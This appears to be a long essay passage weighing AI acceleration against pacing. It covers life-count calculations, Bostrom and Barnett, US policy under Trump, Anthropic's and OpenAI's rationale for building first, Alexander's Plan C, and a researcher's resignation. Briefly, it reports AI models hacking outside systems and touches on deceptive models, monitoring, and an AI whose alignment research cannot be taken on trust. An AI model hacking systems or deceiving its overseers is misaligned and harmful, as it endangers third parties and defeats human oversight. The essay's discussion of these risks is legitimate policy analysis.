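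A rough calculation shows how much the case for delaying advanced AI depends on whom we count. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The calculation assumes, generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, so a year's delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. It also assumes that developers would use the year to lower the risk of human extinction a little. The second row of the table assumes that if humanity survives, a trillion more people will live over the next million years. If that future started a year late, about a million fewer of those people would live.

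| Who counts | Lives lost to a year's delay | Expected lives saved if risk falls by 0.1 percentage points | Expected lives saved if risk falls by 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 60 million | 8 million | 80 million |
| People now alive and future generations | 61 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |

If only living people count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If future generations also count, a reduction of 0.006 points is enough. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about a delay that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, because that figure falls between the two thresholds.

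Nick Bostrom made the case for counting future generations in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that the galaxies near ours could support more than 10^23 people, so every second before we settle them wastes an immense number of possible lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

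Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, rejects this reasoning and favours acceleration. He argues that an AI that killed all 8 billion people would be a disaster for them, but that it would survive and could settle the galaxies itself. An asteroid, by contrast, might leave the Earth lifeless. He also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty. He therefore focuses on the people alive now, and argues that any AI strong enough to kill them all would also be strong enough to cure their diseases.

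Barnett's point about the asteroid is a good one, but the long-term loss is smaller only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having. If an AI killed everyone, that would be some reason to doubt its values, even if it were conscious. The long-term effect of extinction is also easier to predict than most, because there would be no later generations of humans.

Barnett accepts that caution can be worthwhile even when only people alive today are counted. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers are consistent with the first row of the table, where a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 points to be worthwhile. But his estimate that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths is too high, since at present rates about 600 million people die from all causes in ten years.

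Barnett disagrees with his opponents mostly about facts. He believes that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and that AI models have become better behaved in the same way. This process works for faults that people survive, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. The hacking incidents of 2026 also weaken his evidence that models are becoming more reliable as they become more capable.

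Bostrom (2026) returns to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time considering only people who already exist. He likens building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. In his simplest model, building it raises average life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 97 percent. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence abolished ageing, even a 3 percent chance of success gives them an average of 42.

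Bostrom has warned against reading this as a claim that a 97 percent risk would be acceptable. The simple model compares building superintelligence only with never building it, but developers could also build it a few years later, when it might be safer. The model also treats a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for the ordinary years that nearly everyone would lose. His fuller models account for progress in safety research and for each extra year of life mattering less than the one before. Under many assumptions, they favour moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

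Accelerationists can't fairly cite *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as Bostrom's overall judgement. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had left out the perspective of reducing extinction risk for its own sake, and that other factors would matter to such a judgement. The paper's comparison to surgery is also incomplete. A patient can refuse an operation, but a handful of companies would be imposing the risk on everyone, including 20-year-olds who could wait much longer than 80-year-olds.

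### Acceleration as American policy

Donald Trump made acceleration the policy of the United States in January 2025. On his first day back in office, he revoked an order by President Biden requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", promised fewer regulations and faster data centre permits, but also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

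Several of the people involved were close to Andreessen's circle. The investor David Sacks was Trump's AI adviser, or "czar," until March 2026, and Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen's own firm. Accelerationists therefore had access to power, but that doesn't show that Verdon's philosophy persuaded anyone there. Trump talks about growth and about beating China, and a later section covers the China argument. Hyams thinks accelerationists adopted that argument because "delay is murder" loses votes. He also notes that the administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which is hard to square with a race for survival.

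The first real test of the policy came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls* reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Bill Gates backed him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that on the same day he called the danger a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation. According to Alberto, Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman suggested in reply that a slowdown could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

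On 19 September Trump went further and announced an "AI Force" modelled on his Space Force. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, which he thought might grow to a quarter of the American economy. He said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad. Courts can punish a company after its AI has done harm, and the prospect of punishment makes companies more careful, but this works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

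Ten days later Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on AI, which he now calls "Super Intelligence". He had just ordered federal agencies to use that term for all AI, including systems far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

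Each company that signed agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later laws.

Outside audits would be valuable if the auditors could see everything and publish what they found. But the accord doesn't limit speed, which is presumably why Huang could sign it alongside Amodei. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The case for trusting the companies was weakened on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal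 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Trump did not extend the idea abroad. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### An accelerationist argument for pacing

Some people who want AI to advance quickly also want to pace it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) tries to persuade others who want rapid progress to support pacing, using the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Rao is also critical of effective altruists, e/acc's usual opponents. Four days after the essay first appeared, he published another subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

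The slogan adapts a saying from military training, "slow is smooth, smooth is fast". A soldier who rushes to reload a rifle fumbles it and loses more time than he saved. An industry can also lose time by rushing. Suppose one industry improves its technology by 12 percent a month until an accident leads the government to shut it down for six months, while another improves by 10 percent a month without a break. After two years, the first industry's technology is 7.7 times as good as at the start, and the second's is 9.8 times as good.

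Such interruptions have happened. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 because of their capabilities. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, although orders had already been falling.

An accelerationist could accept all this and still doubt that pacing would prevent the accident. If the accident happened anyway, an industry that had paced itself would be shut down too, and would end up further behind. The argument is also stronger for the industry as a whole than for any one company. A company that slows down alone bears the full burden of its caution, and a careless rival can still cause the accident that shuts everyone down. Someone who wants pacing for the sake of speed therefore has a reason to want rules that bind every developer, which is the kind of control from above that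 e/acc's founders set out to oppose.

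## The case for careful developers building first

People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic need a good reason to build it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have offered one in various forms, and it rests on five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one careful group does. The dispute over whether AI is inevitable concerns this premise.
2. Some developers are more careful than others, and their care makes AI safer. The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic since they began is the main evidence for or against this.
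3. The developers in front have an outsized influence on how things turn out. Critics reply that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had little say over its use.
4. A careful group can take the lead, keep it and stay careful. Mathematical models of races, and estimates of how long a lead lasts, bear on this premise.
5. The group's entry speeds up the race, but this does less harm than its influence does good. People who want careful companies to stop unilaterally usually deny this.

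Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins and holds the lead, the risk falls to 10 percent. If it joins and fails to hold the lead, the risk rises to 24 percent, because its rivals have hurried. Joining lowers the risk if p, the company's chance of holding the lead, satisfies

10p + 24(1 − p) < 20

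This is true whenever p is above 29 percent, so the company should join even if it will probably fail. But suppose that if the company stayed out, there would be a 30 percent chance of a worldwide halt that removed the risk, and that joining would eliminate this chance. Staying out then carries a risk of only 14 percent, so the company needs a 71 percent chance of success to justify joining. A moderate doubt about whether AI is inevitable can therefore reverse the conclusion.

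### What the founders wrote

The idea of deliberately building a safe superintelligence is older than today's AI companies. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Until 2006 they described its mission on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* that programmers write a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next.

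Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence soon because he thought it would be good, not because he wanted to beat a careless rival. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's original purpose as accelerating AI. Yudkowsky later came to believe that a superintelligence would not share human values unless its makers learned how to instil them. From 2005 the institute concentrated on the danger, and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt.

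DeepMind's founders also worried about safety. Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) notes that co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. It also quotes co-founder Demis Hassabis, who imagined pausing close to superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could study the systems in detail. Alexander speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, who could then take their time checking their work because nobody would be racing them.

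In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he proposed that the project's mission should be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

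Altman stated the first premise but assumed the second, giving Musk no reason to think Google would be less careful than he would be. OpenAI's leaders still held the first premise eight years later, when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence.

Dario Amodei first planned to get companies to cooperate. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in technology. By 2017 he was at OpenAI and worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how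 the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

This history is good evidence that Amodei's fears are sincere, which is why Alexander tells it. But it also suggests a problem with the fifth premise. Altman founded OpenAI because he didn't want Google to be first, and Amodei founded Anthropic after losing faith in OpenAI's leaders. Each new company was supposed to build safer AI than the one before it, but each also added a strong competitor to the race.

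### Anthropic's theory of change

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the argument by a company acting on it. Anthropic expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and said that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. It accepted that studying the strongest models might speed up dangerous technology, but thought that falling far behind the frontier would slow vital safety research. To limit the harm, it did not publish most of its research on making models more capable. It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until rivals' products had come closer to matching it.

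Anthropic considered three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods solve most of the alignment problem. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more intelligent than they are, and must not build one. Anthropic said its job would then be to prove the danger and warn people.

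The case for building first is strongest in the intermediate world, where a careful developer could succeed and a careless one could fail. If alignment is easy, who builds AI matters much less, at least for avoiding accidents. If alignment is impossible, a careful developer will fail too. Anthropic also warned that the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that developers should assume they may be in the pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they aren't. That warning is hard to reconcile with building stronger models every few months.

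In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains the founding of Anthropic mainly through the second premise. When people asked him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, he thought the question wrongly treated the risks as fixed, because they "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". In his account, a company that chose well could make its own models safe and then improve everyone else's by setting an example that others follow, so it doesn't need to finish first. He therefore denies that a race to the top is a rush to build safe AI first, though he admits that leading both strengthens the example and speeds up the field.

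Zvi thinks this whole position depends on the belief that competent, moderately cautious people can make AI safe, a belief Amodei asserts without defending. He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time if the belief were false.

### How being in front could make AI safer

Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models in 2023 was safety research, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told US senators the same. Some dangers may appear only in systems about as capable as people. Researchers can't study deception, for instance, in a model too weak to deceive anyone. Some safety methods also need a strong model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model doesn't understand well enough to apply. Researchers will also need large models to prove that large models are very dangerous, if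 that turns out to be true.

History partly supports the argument that alignment research needs capable models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and mostly worked on theory and small test problems. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and if he is right, researchers have plenty to study before anyone builds stronger ones. They also don't need to work for the leading company, because a developer six months behind has far better models than anyone had in 2023, and a leader can let outside researchers study its models.

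A lead also gives a company time and money to be careful. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring a model more closely during training, or by delaying when something looks wrong. Both are expensive, he says, so a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. He concludes that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, the automation start-up that Matthew Barnett co-founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

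Even a careless rival that is behind can weaken a leader's caution. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Amodei places more hope in rivals copying good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. Zvi praises both commitments but reports that neither company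 is providing everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

This mechanism works best for practices that help a company recruit and have few drawbacks. A company that publishes its safety methods might attract recruits and lose nothing important. But if it delays a model for six months, a rival that refuses to do the same gets ahead. The race to the top may therefore spread many useful practices but not delays, which matter most if AI is advancing too fast.

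A law requiring the same delay of everyone could solve this problem, and a leading company has some influence over legislation. Its staff know how the systems work, and it can show that a rule is practical by following it first. In his November essay, Amodei proposes federal legislation that includes independent audits and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

Sceptics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Alexander answers that independent researchers are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. This is a good reply to the charge that companies invented the danger, though people who sincerely fear AI can still prefer rules that suit their own company.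 Researchers also don't have to build frontier AI to be heard. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers.

The best evidence for building first comes from computer security. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as Zvi described in *AI #163*. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to security companies so they could repair the software before attackers had a similar tool. If criminals had had this ability first, they could have broken into a huge number of computers.

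A similar case arose in December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies joined the US government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Recent advances in code-breaking had made this more urgent. Zvi argues in *AI #197* that such discoveries could be terrifying if American companies that keep their models private did not have a large lead.

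The head start on hacking was short, since officials found similar abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. Programmers can still repair a lot of software in a few months, because they usually know how to fix a flaw once someone shows it to them. The same head start would help much less against an engineered virus, since vaccinating billions of people takes longer than updating software.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies the idea to AI systems. He hopes people can use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But according to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks that developers are not on course to manage this and that it would require a limit on how fast AI improves. If so, a careful company can't provide this defence just by moving faster than everyone else.

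### What a careful newcomer adds to the race

Whether a new AI company does more good than harm depends partly on how much others already spend on safety. In the forum discussion *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one commenter estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on AI capabilities. On those figures, a company that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by 11 and raise capabilities spending by 0.5%. Another commenter replied that alignment is a much harder problem, so the same money buys less progress, and that most alignment discoveries also help make AI more capable.

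The calculation also leaves out how rivals react. A start-up that raises a billion dollars and builds one of the world's best models may frighten its competitors into spending tens of billions more. Frontier companies also spend more on capabilities than on safety, because training and running large models is extremely expensive.

In their paper "Existential Risk and Growth", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster progress may be safer in the long run because societies spend less time in each dangerous phase and become richer, so people can afford more protection. James Pethokoukis explains the paper in his newsletter essay *AI acceleration* (2025).

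The first reason depends on whether the danger comes from the time spent developing AI or from the steps themselves. Suppose developing safe AI takes ten steps, and each year along the way carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18 percent if the work takes 20 years and about 5 percent if it takes five. But if the 1 percent risk comes with each step, when someone builds a stronger system, the total is about 10 percent at any speed. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous because developers have less time to test, the faster route is worse.

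Nuclear weapons fit the first case fairly well, since a war could start in any year they exist. Losing control of a new AI model fits the second better. The paper therefore supports economic growth in general more than it supports shortening the gap between frontier models.

### Plan C, step by step

Scott Alexander has made the most detailed recent case for a careful lead. He would prefer a worldwide pause, his Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen, and he thinks many of humanity's chances of survival lie in the fallback, Plan C. Vitalik, who opposes Plan C, sets it out in four steps:

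1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release that AI at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

The pause would require rival companies to trust one another and agree on when the danger had arrived. It might also be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some useful ways of coordinating would need government support.

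Choosing the moment of release would be just as hard. A company that waited a month too long might see a careless rival release its own superintelligence first, while one that released too early would lose time it could have spent on safety. Companies would have to estimate their rivals' progress from rumours and published test scores. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do. He makes this point about promises to pause if others pause, but it applies equally to Plan C.

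In Alexander's scenario, developers would use imperfect methods to keep their AI systems well-behaved long enough for the systems to take over alignment research. He doesn't expect human researchers to solve alignment by themselves between the pause and the release. In a forum comment, he imagined 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a "subjective century", or as much thinking as a person would do in 100 years. He assumed there would be about a year in which each advance as large as the step between successive numbered GPT models took months, before such advances began to take days. He also assumed that people could persuade companies to give alignment more resources, since the companies already have alignment teams and budgets.

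Ten thousand researchers working for a century would do a million years of work. To do the same work in a six-month lead, ten thousand copies of an AI would each have to think 200 times as fast as a person. That may be possible, but faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. If testing an idea means training a large model for three weeks, the copies have to wait three weeks for the result. The company also can't simply take the AI's word that the research is sound, since it needs the research because it isn't sure that the AI is aligned.

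Alexander nevertheless thinks that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 percent chance of working. He started with his overall estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI will lead to doom. He guessed that a well-run Plan C would carry a little less than half that risk, because it would be a much better situation than he expects in practice.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He thinks countries should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign lab from building superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the few cases where the American government took alignment very seriously and China did not.

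Alexander's 90 percent is a judgement about how favourable the situation would be, not a figure derived from estimates of whether each step would succeed. It also assumes that companies carry out Plan C well. Suppose they do so half the time, with a 10 percent risk of doom. For the overall risk to be 25 percent, the risk in the other half of cases would have to be 40 percent. Alexander can therefore be optimistic about the plan and still think the outcome depends heavily on whether companies follow it. Even a 10 percent risk of killing 8 billion people would be terrible to accept if any safer choice existed.

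Vitalik objects to the plan on moral grounds and also doubts it will work. He borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier essays between weapons that work better for good people and weapons that work equally well for everyone. Honest argument is the first kind, since it is easier to argue well for something true, and violence is the second. Building the most powerful AI before one's rivals is also the second kind, because it would work just as well for people who wrongly believe they are the good ones. If every company that considers itself careful follows Plan C, they will all race.

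Alexander replied with some analogies, which Pace quotes. Alexander hates war, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons, but he would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. Pace prefers a different analogy, in which the government of Mexico discovers that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow it. A second group of citizens decides to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too.

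In Alexander's examples, no higher authority can stop both sides, but in Pace's, a government might. The choice between them therefore depends largely on the first premise. Alexander's military examples also make building AI look more protective than it is. A country's nuclear weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but one company's superintelligence does not automatically prevent a rival's from escaping control. Under Plan C, the careful company would also have to use its AI to stop the rival or to defend everyone against whatever the rival built, which might give the company more power than any government has today.

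### The case for a democratic lead

Governments and many AI developers apply the same reasoning to countries. Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) made the most influential case that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. He expected AI to match human researchers by the late 2020s and then automate AI research, which might soon lead to superintelligence. As Pethokoukis explains in *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner thought that whoever reached superintelligence first could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. He warned that China might steal the key discoveries because AI companies protected them badly.

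Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety reasons. A country one or two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous point and work on alignment, while a country two months ahead would feel it had to keep going. He wanted democratic countries to build AI together and then create a system to prevent its spread, somewhat like the one for nuclear weapons.

He did not think private companies would stay in control. He called it "an insane proposition" that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. If he was right, a careful company might win the race and then lose its say over what happened next. The national argument would still hold, but the argument for founding a careful company would be much weaker.

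Amodei described a similar strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", also in 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that joined it. He hoped authoritarian states would eventually find it better to cooperate than to compete.

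Export controls are the most practical part of this strategy. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, can design them, make them or build the machines that make them. Those countries' governments can therefore slow China down by restricting sales. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the American controls. According to Zvi, he also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Zvi thinks the advantage is even larger than Amodei says.

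Export controls lengthen a lead by slowing the follower, whereas under Plan C the leader speeds up. More effective controls therefore weaken the case for racing, and someone who fears a Chinese lead can support both chip controls and slower frontier AI development in the United States, as Amodei has since September 2026.

The national argument also changes the meaning of the second premise. Amodei's main worry about authoritarian states is what they would do with an AI that obeyed them. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could watch everyone, replace disobedient soldiers with machines and perhaps rule forever. This is an excellent reason to want democracies ahead if developers know how to control what they build, but a much weaker reason to hurry if they don't, because an uncontrolled AI is equally dangerous whichever country builds it.

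Many people outside the United States also have reason to worry about an American monopoly. Vitalik sympathises with Chinese and other developers who release their models for anyone to download and run. He argues that a technology so important to prosperity should not belong to a small group in one country, who could decide which foreigners become second-class citizens. But terrorists and dictators can download these models too, which is dangerous, especially if AI becomes strong enough to help build biological weapons.

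The Chinese government rejects the idea of a democratic lead. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop the technology, whatever their political system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese officials have repeatedly accused the United States of using national security as an excuse for its chip controls.

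China has an obvious interest in equal access while it is behind, and its promises about AI deserve as much checking as anyone else's. But American talk of a decisive advantage gives China a reason to race even if it would otherwise prefer not to. A Chinese official who read Aschenbrenner's essay could conclude that China must build superintelligence first, for the same reasons he gave Americans. The two governments have at least begun to talk about accidents. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could be useful even if the two countries keep competing.

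## The case for stopping without waiting for others

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Five days later, the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

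Coxon rejected the argument for building advanced AI first. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the danger to heart. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", which he considered an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He thought anyone who joins the race in order to speed up alignment work ought to be extraordinarily sure that no better course exists. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed his posts in Turkish, shows that he favored agreements among American labs. He thought incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more practical, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

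According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He left believing that no company could responsibly build AI beyond the human level without government action or an industry-wide slowdown.

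Some of AI's boosters called Coxon's resignation part of a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Friends and safety campaigners did help spread his posts, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the first post appeared. But although he still had shares in OpenAI, he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any there. The careful publicity also doesn't make his warning false.

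His colleagues' replies made the warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon and these colleagues therefore see much the same danger but disagree about whether it is a reason to stop.

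### SURA and Plan A

SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is Scott Alexander's label for a view he opposes. It holds that, whatever anyone else does, companies that take alignment seriously should stop, their employees should quit even if they think their employer is better than its rivals, and countries that take alignment seriously should restrict AI. Alexander adds that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Few people hold all three positions. Coxon quit without waiting for anyone, but he asked for coordination. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, comes close to SURA's position on employees. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that "You don’t get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic". Yet her organisation campaigns for an international treaty, which is also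 Alexander's first choice and the core of what he calls Plan A.

Alexander sketched such a treaty in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China would slow the training of new models, keep running the ones they had, and monitor each other's data centres. They would agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause, and on green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before lifting it. Alexander argues that China has the stronger incentive to accept because it is behind. The opponent in the dialogue never engages with the treaty because he keeps mistaking it for a proposal that the United States stop alone.

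Some of the people who would have to pause say they are willing. In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too. He answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard. Shapira replays a clip of the exchange in *Special Report*.

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a paper from the American policy institute RAND, uses a mathematical model to study how hard it would be for two rival states to keep an agreement to stop. The states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. Then, until human-level AI arrives, they repeatedly choose whether to comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to its rival that they have stopped. The threat of punishment also weakens as the technology gets closer,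 because little time remains to carry it out. This gives a country a good reason to act before its rivals do, at least by setting up the inspections and registers of computing power that a treaty would need.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it bizarre that some people fear a pause might never end. She likens them to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. People are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe, and she thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. The long American break in ordering nuclear reactors is a partial counterexample, but other countries kept building them, and AI has many more customers who would want it back.

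### What Zvi concedes to Alexander

Alexander's main worry about SURA is that the treaty won't happen. Humanity would then depend on Plan C, in which careful companies use their lead to work on alignment. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about the problem. If those companies stop and those people quit, they hand the lead to whoever cares least. Supporters of building first can make this reply to nearly every argument for stopping alone.

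Zvi accepts much of Alexander's argument. He agrees that people should prepare for a world without a treaty, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it strictly. But he doubts that one more person or company acting on it would do such damage. If all 100 alignment researchers at a company quit, for example, its safety work would end, but if three quit and explained why on television, managers might listen more to the other 97. Zvi expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C as well as Plan A, because both go better when more people take the danger seriously.

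He also argues that the world as a whole should work on both a treaty and the fallback, but that a single campaigner or organisation can sensibly choose one. He rejects Alexander's claim that people worried about AI have reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and says that even a weak version is a minority view among them.

### If nobody can align a superintelligence

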